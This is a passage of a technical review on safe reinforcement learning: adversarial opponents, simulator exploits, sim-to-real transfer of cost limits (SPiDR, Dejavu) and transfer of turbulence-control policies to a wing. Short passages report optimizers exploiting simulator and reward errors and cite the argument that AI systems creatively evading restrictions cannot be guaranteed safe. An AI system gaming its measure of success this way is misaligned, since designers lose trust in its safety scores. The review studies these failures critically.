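The natural defence is to continue training the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass and reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both opponents resisted the adversary just as well and kept most of its skill against the normal blocker, which won 57% of games, about 10 percentage points more than against the original runner.

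Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the defended runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they beat the original runner too. But they won in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers took this as a sign that the defence had worked against attempts to confuse the runner and had forced the new adversaries to rely on physical contact. They suggested training against a growing collection of different opponents.

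*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to keep moving under attack, addresses a weakness in this kind of defence. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the robot's. Earlier analyses found that such an attacker may stop improving, and the robot then learns to resist only a weak opponent. *Keep on Going* instead trains the attacker to maximize

$$V^{\text{adv}}(s) - V^{m}(s),$$

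where $V^{m}$ is the robot's own expected reward and $V^{\text{adv}}$ is an expected attack reward for causing safety failures. The attacker thus has a direct incentive to make the robot fail. The experience of Gleave and colleagues suggests how to judge any such defence: freeze the finished policy and train a fresh attacker against it.

The same method could serve as a safety test even when no real agent is hostile. A researcher could replace the reward for winning with the victim's safety cost, for example by training a simulated pedestrian to maximize a delivery robot's safety cost. This could expose weaknesses that ordinary test episodes might never reveal. In You Shall Not Pass, random opponents beat the runner in less than 1% of games, while the trained adversary beat it in 86%. A passer-by would therefore probably not strike a harmful pose by accident. If the trained attacker finds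 no weakness, that is only weak evidence that the robot is safe, because a better attacker might find one.

### Whether a simulator exploit matters outside the simulator

Sims's swimmers got their speed from integration errors, which a real animal cannot exploit, so that speed is not evidence about real swimming. After Sims fixed the simulator, his creatures evolved ordinary ways of moving. Lehman and colleagues call such cases "unintended debugging". An exploit is therefore evidence about the simulator, but it is poor evidence that an agent tends to break rules, because the agent cannot distinguish an error, such as a kick from a badly computed collision, from a law of nature, such as gravity.

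However, a policy can repeat its actions in the real world even if they no longer earn the reward they earned in simulation. Feldt's controllers learned to brake with enormous force. The simulator recorded almost no stress, but on a real carrier the aircraft and pilot would have felt that force. The ANYmal policies likewise had nearly perfect safety records in the simulation where they trained. An exploit is therefore a good reason to discard the policy's safety score and to keep the policy off hardware until someone has retrained and retested it.

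Faulty rewards carry over to real robots more directly. A real arm would earn the same mistaken reward for flipping a brick, and a hand in front of a real camera could fool a person just as well. A weakness to adversarial opponents is in the policy's network, so it would remain when the policy runs on a robot. But an attacker would have to reproduce the harmful pose with a real body, and noisy sensors might blur the pose.

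Dharna and colleagues argue more broadly that if AI systems can get around restrictions in creative ways, nobody can guarantee that they are safe to deploy. Their cases and those of Lehman and colleagues show that many kinds of optimization find errors in the measure of success. But both are collections of surprising cases, and Lehman and colleagues selected theirs from 90 submissions, so they can't show how often exploits occur or how serious they typically are.

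Fixing an error and retraining is necessary, but it may only expose another error. William Punch worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, using a model of the forces between atoms that the physicists had checked carefully. His evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but they ended the collaboration after the algorithm found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law.

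## Whether safety results carry over to real robots

A policy can meet its cost limit in simulation without exploiting any error in the physics, and still break the limit on a real robot. The difference between how the simulator and the real system behave is called the sim-to-real gap. The gap often lowers the reward a little, but it can matter more for a cost limit, because training tends to push policies right up to the limit. For example, on the easiest Goal task in CRAX, five constrained methods finished with costs between 24.8 and 25.2, with a limit of 25. If costs on a real robot were 2% higher, all five would exceed the limit.

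### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from wrong values for mass, friction or damping in otherwise correct equations. Better measurements can correct these values. Other errors come from effects that the equations leave out. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a simulated race car on a simplified model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground, so the model could not reproduce a skid with any choice of parameters.

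Motors are a common source of error. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) names mismatched motor models as one of the main causes of the gap between simulation and reality. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) describes earlier work that greatly reduced this gap for a complex robot by adding a motor model learned from real data.

Some physical quantities have no single correct value. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) studies a simulated robot that pushes a peg into a hole at an angle. Contact conditions vary with the material, its thickness, how firmly the workpiece is clamped and the friction between the surfaces. The robot does not know the friction before it starts pushing.

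Despite these problems, many policies do transfer. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports zero-shot transfer (with no further training on the real system) to six robots: a hand, an arm, three humanoids and the four-legged Unitree Go1. These results are good evidence that MuJoCo is accurate enough to train real robots to walk or handle objects, but much weaker evidence about how often the robots would exceed a cost limit while doing so.

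### Domain randomization

A designer who is unsure of a parameter can train the policy across a range of values. This is domain randomization. Before each episode, the program draws a set of parameters $\xi$, such as friction and mass, from a distribution $P$ that the designer chooses. With a cost limit $d$, the problem becomes to

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[J_{C,\xi}(\pi)\right] \le d,$$

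where $J_\xi$ and $J_{C,\xi}$ are the expected total reward and cost in the simulation with parameters $\xi$. The policy has to work in many slightly different worlds, so it cannot depend on one exact value of friction. But the constraint applies to the average cost over all of these worlds, whereas the robot will work in only one.

Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second has 0.4 metres in which to stop. If friction limits its braking, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. The designer doesn't know how slippery the floor is, so she draws $\mu$ uniformly from 0.4 to 0.8 in simulation. The robot needs more than 0.4 metres whenever $\mu$ is below about 0.51, so it crashes in about 27% of episodes. If each crash has a cost of 1, the average cost is about 0.27 per episode, and the policy passes a cost limit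 of 0.3.

On a real floor with $\mu = 0.4$, the robot needs 0.51 metres to stop. It crashes every time, at about 0.93 metres per second, and its average cost is more than three times the limit. The simulator computed friction correctly, and its range of friction values included that of the real floor. The policy still passed in simulation because its good results on floors with better grip offset its crashes on slippery ones.

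If the agent earns more reward for going faster, training will increase its speed to about 2.02 metres per second, where it crashes in exactly 30% of the simulations. Widening the range of friction can make this worse. With friction between 0.4 and 1.0, the robot could drive at 2.13 metres per second and still meet the 30% limit, because more of the floors would have good grip.

A stricter designer could require the robot to stop on every floor in the range, which lowers the maximum speed to 1.77 metres per second. Robust reinforcement learning takes this approach by training for the worst case in a set of possible worlds. This removes the problem with averaging, but the set still has to include the real world. At 1.77 metres per second, the robot would need 0.53 metres to stop on a floor with $\mu = 0.3$ and would crash there too.

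As and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which small errors defeat domain randomization whatever distribution the designer chooses. The agent has two actions, and either one may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. With illustrative numbers, the probabilities could be:

| Action | In every simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 60% |
| Second | 50% | 55% |

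Suppose the cost limit allows a probability of up to 55%. The agent chooses the first action because it earns more reward and meets the limit in simulation, but that action exceeds the limit in reality. All the simulations have the same error, so training in more of them would not help.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

The method that As and colleagues propose, SPiDR, starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

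$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[D_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

The first term is the average cost in simulation. $D_\xi$ measures how far the simulator's predictions of the next state are from reality, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. It is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the expected future cost can change as the state changes. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for small errors adding up over many steps, and is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. In that case, an average error of 0.01 per step with $L = 5$ could make the real cost almost 5 higher than the simulated cost, so a policy would need a simulated cost of about 20 or less to guarantee a real cost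 within a limit of 25.

The size of the second term depends on the policy. An agent can reduce it by avoiding states in which the simulator is inaccurate. Nobody can calculate the simulator's error without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between differently randomized simulators as a substitute:

1. Draw parameters for the main simulation, and draw $n$ more sets for comparison.
2. Let the policy choose an action, and advance the main simulation by one step.
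3. Run each comparison simulator for one step from the same state with the same action.
4. Calculate the variance of each component of the predicted next state, and add these variances together to get $v(s,a)$.
5. Replace the cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
6. Train the policy on the increased cost with an ordinary constrained algorithm, such as CRPO, and leave the limit unchanged.

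SPiDR changes only the cost, so designers can keep their existing training software. When As and colleagues varied the number of comparison simulators on three tasks, SPiDR stayed within the limit on all three with eight or more. Using as many as 32 slowed training only slightly.

In the friction example, the simulators' predictions agree as long as the robot brakes at no more than about 3.9 metres per second squared, because every floor in the range provides that much grip. Harder braking makes the robot skid on some floors but not on others, so the predictions differ and the penalty rises. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to brake earlier or approach more slowly. But on a real floor with $\mu = 0.3$, the robot would start to skid at 2.9 metres per second squared. If it braked at 3.5, it would skid even though every simulator predicted that it would not.

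The safety guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The expected future cost changes gradually as the state changes.
- The real system behaves much like the average of the randomized simulators, and no single simulator is far from that average.
- The possible states lie within a bounded region.
- The simulators' predictions always differ by at least a minimum amount.
- $\lambda$ is large enough, but still allows some policy to meet the limit.

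According to As and colleagues, the assumption of a minimum difference is mild because real systems have noise. It seems less mild for a deterministic simulator such as ordinary MuJoCo. If none of the randomized parameters affects a step, all the simulators predict the same next state and the penalty is zero. The second assumption is also hard to check before deployment, because it concerns the size of the gap that the designer is trying to guard against.

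### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real machines. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without leaving a rectangular area or hitting any of three virtual or physical obstacles.

The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at high speed counted for more than a gentle touch, and every step outside the area added a cost of 1. The other machine, a Unitree Go1, had to walk at commanded speeds. It incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its maximum angle, because the legs can strike each other when the joints move too far. The robot can measure its joint angles accurately, which is partly why As and colleagues chose this cost.

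As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots, while the SPiDR policies stayed within it on both. They found the same pattern when they repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC.

The safer policies lost little reward. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount when moved from simulation to hardware. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal.

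A simpler remedy would be to train with a lower limit to leave room for error. When As and colleagues tried limits of 7.5 and 0 on the car, the real cost fell, but not by enough. With the limit of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

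They also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method by James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman. RAMU trains in a single simulation and gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future reward and cost. On the Go1, the RAMU policy followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while the SPiDR policy completed every trial without falling. This is weak evidence against RAMU's basic idea, since As and colleagues used its default settings and did not combine it with domain randomization, which they think could improve transfer.

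The more important reservation is about how they choose $\lambda$. They roughly estimate it in simulation, so that the penalty is about as large as the cost. They then test the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial value is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. But a designer cannot confirm beforehand that the initial value is large enough. The experiments show that a suitable penalty exists for each machine, but are less convincing about whether a designer could find it without real trials.

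Ten trials without a fall, like FluidGym's ten test episodes, are too few to establish a low failure rate. The robot's true rate of falls could still be about 26%.

### Testing in a second simulation

Hardware trials are slow, so researchers often use a sim-to-sim test, in which a deliberately different simulation stands in for reality. The Real-World RL suite provides tasks for this purpose. It adds safety constraints and changed physics to a set of standard MuJoCo tasks. As and colleagues used four of them, and some of the changes appeared only in the test:

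| Task | What the constraint limits | What changes only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Position of the cart | Length of the pole |
| Two-legged walker | Speed of the joints | Length of the torso |
| Four-legged runner | Angles of the joints | Density of the torso, friction, strength of one motor control |
| Walking humanoid | Angles of the joints | Friction, strength of the knees |

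The six simulated tasks were four Real-World RL tasks, a Safety Gym task with changed mass and damping, and a simulated version of the race car. In the car task, the test simulation included tyre forces and motor details that the training simulation left out. SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, while domain randomization exceeded it on all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the Real-World RL tasks but exceeded the limit with the car. RAMU's good results with changed parameters did not predict its performance when the test included forces missing from training.

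Moving an agent to a different physics engine is another way to introduce such errors. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) describes a study in which agents trained in MuJoCo still performed their tasks in other engines, while agents trained in PyBullet did not transfer at all. An agent that works in only one engine has probably learned something specific to that engine. Success in two engines is weaker evidence about how the agent would perform on a real robot, because both engines may leave out the same effects.

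*Protective Policy Transfer* used this kind of test for safety. It moved policies for three simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, from the DART engine to MuJoCo, and counted the unsafe trials during the transfer. The agent switches between one policy for the task and another that protects the robot. To make the two simulators differ more, the researchers also changed the physics in MuJoCo, for instance by giving one of a walker's feet a mass between 2 and 15 kilograms.

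A transfer test between physics engines may cover only part of a task. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) reports that a policy for grasping mugs by the handle, trained in PhysX, kept most of its performance in Newton without retraining. However, the policy controlled only the approach and when the gripper closed. A standard procedure then stabilized the grip and lifted the mug. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the policy itself would drop the mug, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

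Researchers also need to check that a result holds in the original simulator before they test whether it transfers. In *PhySA* (2026), a single MuJoCo run reduced a humanoid's joint acceleration by 59.5%, which would make its movements much smoother. Three repeat runs in MuJoCo reduced it by 7.2% on average, and three in the Isaac simulator by 2.2%. Neither average was statistically significant. Most of the drop from 59.5% appeared within MuJoCo, but someone who compared only the first run with the Isaac average would have blamed the change of simulator. *PhySA* measured smoothness rather than safety, but a low safety cost from a single run could mislead in the same way.

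### Certifying a policy from real recordings

SPiDR changes how a policy learns, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy the policy. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose Dejavu, a statistical test for that decision. It requires an older policy that already runs safely on the real system, and it uses recordings of that policy to estimate how much cost a new candidate would incur. The older policy keeps controlling the real system until a candidate passes the test.

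The estimate relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would choose more often. The weight for step $t$ is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If the candidate has a 60% chance of taking the recorded action and the older policy had a 50% chance, the weight is 60/50, or 1.2. If the weight at the next step is 0.9, the two multiply to 1.08, so a cost of 1 at that step counts as 1.08. Averaged over enough recordings, the weighted costs equal the candidate's expected cost on the real system. The calculation doesn't use the simulator, so the simulator's errors don't affect the estimate. But the older policy must vary its actions, since its recordings contain no information about actions it never takes.

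Dejavu then uses a betting scheme to decide whether the cost is low enough. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. After each recorded episode, the gambler's money changes according to

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\left[1 + b_n(m - Y_n)\right],$$

where $Y_n$ is the weighted cost of the episode, $m$ is the limit on the same scale, and $b_n$ is a stake chosen before the episode. Cheap episodes increase the money and costly ones reduce it. If the candidate's true average is at or above the limit, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Dejavu accepts the candidate when it does. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the money has to reach 50 units.

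Many statistical tests require a fixed number of episodes and become less reliable if an engineer checks the results early. With Dejavu, the engineer can check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

A system that improves repeatedly needs many tests, and each adds a small chance of accepting an unsafe policy. Dejavu splits a fixed total chance of error among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share carries over to later tests. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 7.5% chance of error for all the tests together and 2.5% for the first policy. The chance that any deployed policy's expected cost exceeds the limit should therefore be at most 10%. The limit does not apply to the cost of single episodes.

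The guarantee assumes that the first policy is safe or passes a test on its own recordings. The candidate must not be trained on the recordings used to test it. Episodes must be independent, and the real system must not change over time, which excludes a robot whose gearbox is wearing out. The multiplied weights must also stay below a known maximum. Dejavu caps any that exceed it, which can make the estimated cost too low.

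### Dejavu's results and the data it needs

Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu with 20 seeds on HalfCheetah with a speed limit, Safety Gym's Goal task and IcyLake, a 4×4 gridworld. The "production" environments, which stand in for the real system, were also simulated, so this was a sim-to-sim test with no robot. For HalfCheetah, the motors in production were 10% to 30% stronger than in the training simulation, and the mass and damping were slightly lower. In the Goal task, each action also took effect one step late.

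They compared four methods:

| Method | Where the policy learns | Kept to the safety requirement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | In production | No, often exceeded the limit | Highest |
| SPiDR | In simulation | Yes | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI, an older testing method | In production | Yes | Barely improved |
| Dejavu | In simulation | Yes | Highest of the safe methods |

Tangri and Calliess note that they tuned SPiDR's penalty $\lambda$ separately for each production environment, while Dejavu did not need such tuning. They tried up to five values of $\lambda$, each on three production seeds. For HalfCheetah, they first estimated 7 from simulation but ended up using 0.1. This supports the concern about the original hardware tests, since in practice SPiDR seems to need some real data to set its penalty well.

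Dejavu needs much more data, however. It used an average of 9.6 million production steps per seed on HalfCheetah, which would take more than five days on a robot that made 20 decisions per second. A candidate needs more data the closer its expected cost is to the limit, which was 5 on HalfCheetah, with later costs discounted. The bound that Tangri and Calliess derive implies that a candidate with an expected cost of 1 would need an average of at least 530 episodes to pass the first test, or about 7 hours on the same robot at 1,000 steps per episode. A candidate with an expected cost of 4 would need an average of at least 2,100 episodes, or about 29 hours.

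The formal guarantee does not strictly cover these experiments, because one of its assumptions did not fully hold. If the multiplied weights had never reached their maximum, the average weight would have been 1. With the cut-off, it was 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on Goal and 0.80 on HalfCheetah. If the HalfCheetah average had been 0.80 at every step, the test could have underestimated the candidate's cost by as much as 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because Tangri and Calliess measured the deployed policies' costs separately and found that they met the safety requirement.

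Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 10%. Even if none of the 20 runs had deployed an unsafe policy, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Other ways to cross the gap

Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a 2023 method by Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues, continues training the policy in a more accurate "lab" simulation between the first simulator and the robot. A learned shield guards against unsafe actions. The extra stage can reveal problems before the robot moves, but As and colleagues point out that the lab simulator takes a lot of computing.

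*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes a similar process for a robot whose legs contain closed loops of linked parts.

The robot first learned its movements in the Isaac Lab simulator. Its developers then trained a second policy to imitate those movements in a MuJoCo model. This model included the full linkages, and the developers had checked it against the hardware. They report that policies trained in it transfer reliably to the real robot without further training, and they credit their extensive measurements of the robot's physical properties.

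Another approach lets the policy adapt after deployment. In the friction example, a policy that can't tell the floors apart has to drive at 1.77 metres per second or less to be safe on all of them. A policy that recognized a floor with $\mu = 0.8$ could safely drive there at 2.5 metres per second. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a network to infer such hidden properties from recent experience. The policy is more cautious at first and takes more risk as the estimate improves. However, the robot still has to gather some experience on a floor before the policy can adapt to it.

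Designers can also enforce some limits directly. In the peg task, He and Deng limit both the force on the peg and the controller's gain, which determines how strongly the robot corrects its position. The control software keeps the gain within the permitted range, so that limit would hold on a real robot whatever the friction. The force depends on the contact, so the policy has to learn to limit it. In simulation, the policy completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed gain. The gain limit should carry over to hardware much better than the 85.8% success rate.

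*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to satisfy the constraints with high probability throughout training, provided the initial policy is safe. It reports zero-shot transfer to a Unitree G1 humanoid and to a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. The flights are evidence that the drone's policy transfers, but the mathematical guarantee covers training and does not extend to differences between the simulator and the real drone.

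### Whether simulated rankings hold on hardware

A simulator that gets the exact scores wrong could still be useful for choosing between policies if it ranks them correctly. Researchers check this by running the same policies in simulation and on a robot. They often report Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that $r$ can be unstable when the policies perform similarly on the robot, and that it does not directly measure whether the ranking is right. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, is 0 if the simulator never puts two policies in the wrong order, and grows with the difference in real-robot performance between the policies it misorders.

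Recent results vary widely:

- *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and compared three policies on two tasks. The simulated ranking matched the real one on both, with $r$ at 0.98 and 0.99.
- *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) found average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in two sets of paired tests.
- *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that Isaac Lab's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with real results for pushing a block, but only 0.24 for threading a rope.
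- *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked one task with three policies. Two succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and the third failed in both.

The low figure for rope is not surprising, since rope bends and slides in ways that are hard to simulate. The strongest results come from very few policies, and a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being completely correct.

All four compare how well policies complete a task. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) is closer to the methods in safety benchmarks because it ranks reinforcement learning policies trained in a simulator. It predicts how they will rank on real robots from an estimate of their worst-case performance. But the ranking is based on reward, including a version that emphasizes stability, not a separate safety cost.

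Even a correct ranking would not show whether a policy meets a cost limit. If a simulator underestimates every policy's cost by exactly 5, the simulated costs correlate perfectly with the real ones. But with a limit of 25, any policy with a simulated cost between 20 and 25 would pass in simulation and fail on the robot. In the *DREAM* experiment, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. An error in that direction is inconvenient but fairly harmless, because it makes a policy look worse than it is. On the race car and the Go1, the simulated costs of the policies trained with domain randomization were too low, which is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is.

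## Whether results from fluid simulations carry over to other flows and to hardware

The race car and the four-legged robot ran policies taken straight from a simulator. Flow-control policies are usually transferred in smaller steps. Researchers use "transfer" for moving a policy to another Reynolds number or shape, to a more detailed simulation that needs far more computation, or to real air or water. Success at one of these steps is only weak evidence that a policy will succeed at the others.

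### Another Reynolds number or shape

In the December preprint on HydroGym, Lagemann and colleagues report that controllers trained at one Reynolds number or on one shape adapted to new conditions with about 50% fewer training episodes. That saves a lot of computing, but the controllers had to keep learning in the new flow, so this is not zero-shot transfer. The result measures performance (how quickly the controllers adapted), not how many harmful loads they caused while adapting.

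A change of speed can also upset a controller that needs no training. Close to a wall, turbulence has its own natural units, which depend on the friction force per unit area of wall, $\tau_w$, the density $\rho$ and the viscosity $\nu$ (divided by density, as before):

$$u_\tau = \sqrt{\tau_w/\rho}, \qquad \ell = \nu/u_\tau.$$

In air moving at 3 metres per second, the friction velocity is typically about 0.15 metres per second and the viscous length about 0.1 millimetres.

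In *Physics-guided surrogate learning enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings*, Wang, Suárez and colleagues (2026) varied the height at which controllers sense the flow in a simulated channel. Opposition control reduced friction by 25% when it measured the flow 15 viscous lengths from the wall, but increased friction by 39% when it measured at 25. A sensor at a fixed physical height would go from 15 to 25 viscous lengths if the friction velocity rose by two thirds, for example because the vehicle sped up. Unless the controller was rescaled, it could then increase friction instead of reducing it.

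Wang and colleagues also trained a separate policy at each of three heights. All three policies reduced friction, and the smallest reduction was 11%. They did not test any policy at a height other than the one it was trained at, which would be equivalent to an unplanned change of speed.

### From a channel to a wing

The main experiment in the same work changes the shape and the cost of the simulation together. The target was a simulated section of a NACA4412 wing, a curved profile of the kind used on light aircraft, tilted by 5 degrees at a Reynolds number of 200,000. The procedure had four steps:

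1. Simulate the wing without learned control, and divide the upper surface between 25% and 86% of the distance from front to back into four blocks.
2. Build a simulated channel for each block, with a similar flow near the wall.
3. Train one policy in each channel for 100 episodes.
4. Run each policy on its own block of the wing with no further training.

The policy takes as input the fluctuations in velocity along the wall and away from it, measured 15 viscous lengths above a jet, and sets that jet's speed. Its network has one hidden layer of eight units and 33 adjustable parameters. Many copies run in parallel, and the wing had about 111,000 control points.

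The transfer can work because the structures that sustain turbulence near a wall are much the same everywhere. Thin streaks of slow and fast fluid lie along the wall, with vortices between them, and their sizes and lifetimes in viscous units are similar in a channel and on a wing. When Wang and colleagues moved a policy to the wing, they used the local friction velocity to rescale its observations, the height of its sensors, the maximum speed of its jets and the time between decisions. The policy's inputs were then similar to those in training, even though the flow farther from the wall was quite different.

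To decide whether a channel resembled a block of the wing, they compared two properties of the boundary layer, the slower fluid next to the surface. If $U(y)$ is the average speed at height $y$ and $U_0$ is the speed outside the layer, then

$$\delta^* = \int \left(1 - \frac{U}{U_0}\right)dy, \qquad \theta = \int \frac{U}{U_0}\left(1 - \frac{U}{U_0}\right)dy.$$

The shape factor $H = \delta^*/\theta$ describes how the flow speed rises with distance from the wall. It is 3 if the speed rises linearly, and about 1.3 if most of the rise happens very close to the wall. The other property is a Reynolds number based on $\theta$. Wang and colleagues set this number by changing the channel's own Reynolds number, and set $H$ by adding an artificial force that damps motion towards and away from the wall. In the main configuration, each channel matched its block to within 5%.

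This failed at first for the rear block. Pressure rises towards the back of a wing, which pushes against the slow fluid near the surface and can make it separate from the wing. Flow in a channel always stays attached, so no channel could reproduce a boundary layer on the verge of separating. Wang and colleagues therefore applied suction over the whole control region, at 0.2% of the oncoming air speed. This reduced the standard measure of the opposing pressure from 5.3 to 2.4 in the rear block, and they could then match all four blocks.

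The policies did no learning on the wing, but the method needed data from a wing simulation to match the channels and to know the friction velocity at each point. A designer with a new wing would have to simulate or measure its flow first.

### What the drag figures mean

The abstract of the April 2026 preprint gives reductions of 28.7% in skin-friction drag and 10.7% in total drag, but the friction figure appears to be a slip. The main text gives 27.9%, averaged over the controlled area and compared with a wing that has suction but no other control. In the supplementary table that Wang and colleagues published with the preprint, 28.7% is the reduction in pressure drag, which comes from low pressure behind the wing. Opposition control reduced pressure drag more, by 32.2%, but did worse on friction.

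The table compares each case with the uncontrolled wing. It also includes the results from a revised version, in which Wang and colleagues trained the policies to save energy after paying for the jets:

| Version and control | Friction drag | Pressure drag | Total drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, suction only | +9.4% | −24.1% | −4.2% |
| First, suction and opposition control | +4.7% | −32.2% | −10.2% |
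| First, suction and learned policies | +1.6% | −28.7% | −10.7% |
| Revised, suction only | +9.7% | −22.9% | −3.5% |
| Revised, suction and opposition control | +3.8% | −27.5% | −8.9% |
| Revised, suction and learned policies | −0.1% | −27.2% | −11.1% |

Suction draws the boundary layer closer to the surface, which raises friction. The learned policies do little more than cancel that increase, so the friction drag of the whole wing hardly changed, even though friction in the controlled area was more than a quarter lower than with suction alone. Suction alone also accounts for about a third of the total saving.

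The claim that the learned policies beat opposition control holds for friction and total drag, but the first version's lead in total drag was only half a percentage point, and each case started from a single turbulent flow. The revised lead of 2.2 points is more convincing. Wang and colleagues also tried five settings of opposition control on the wing with suction and used the best, so the comparison is reasonably fair. They estimate a saving of 10.9% for the learned policies and 8.8% for opposition control after subtracting the power for jets and suction. That estimate leaves out the power needed to supply the air, which depends on the hardware.

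Michigan Engineering gives different figures for the HydroGym experiment of August 2026, 38% for friction and 11% for total drag. The difference seems to come mainly from the wing. Wang and colleagues say the earlier HydroGym work used a NACA0012, a symmetric profile, and held it level. They say the pressure rises only mildly on that wing, so a channel is a much better match. They applied a policy from a single channel there, like the one for their front block.

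The 38% is also hard to interpret. Michigan Engineering describes it as the reduction across the wing, whereas the summary of *The HydroGym reinforcement learning platform for fluid dynamics* describes it as a reduction in local friction. Wang and colleagues, whose senior author Ricardo Vinuesa also helped lead HydroGym, use the same number for the policy's advantage over opposition control in total drag. The figure most plausibly refers to local friction. If friction had fallen by 38% over the whole wing and pressure drag had stayed the same, a total saving of 11% would mean friction made up only 29% of the drag. But friction made up 60% on the tilted NACA4412, and its share should be higher on a symmetric wing held level.

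### How much the policies lost on the wing

The first version of the preprint also reports a test without suction, which allows a direct comparison between the channels and the wing. The figures from Wang and colleagues are reductions in local friction:

| Position on the wing, from the front | Learned policy, channel | Learned policy, wing | Opposition control, channel | Opposition control, wing |
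|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| 40–50% | 30.0% | 42.3% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| 50–70% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 22.1% | 20.2% |

The learned policies lost almost no performance, and in the second block they did much better than in training. But blocks on a wing affect each other, which separate channels cannot reproduce, so a block's score also depends on the control applied in other blocks. When Wang and colleagues left the rear block uncontrolled in the revised version, friction there rose by about 6%, apparently because of the policies upstream. Steady blowing in the rear block gave a net local saving of 25.5% instead and raised the saving in the block ahead of it from 18.8% to 21.6%, but the net saving for the whole wing fell from 5.0% to 4.8%.

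A safety cost would need to count harmful loads downstream of the jets as well as at the jets. Otherwise, a policy could pass while making the flow worse downstream.

Both wings existed only in simulation, and both experiments measured performance. The NACA4412 simulation had about 220 million grid points, and simulating ten flow-over times (the time air takes to pass the wing) took about a million processor-core hours. Wang and colleagues estimate that training a policy in a channel is about 10,500 times more efficient than training it on the wing. Training on an airfoil is more practical at lower Reynolds numbers. *Active Control of Turbulent Airfoil Flows Using Adjoint-based Deep Learning* (Liu, Hickling and MacArt, 2025) describes controllers trained that way at a Reynolds number of 50,000, with the lift-to-drag ratio as the objective. An airliner's wing in cruise operates at Reynolds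 numbers in the tens of millions, far above those in either wing simulation.

### Learning in the tank or the tunnel

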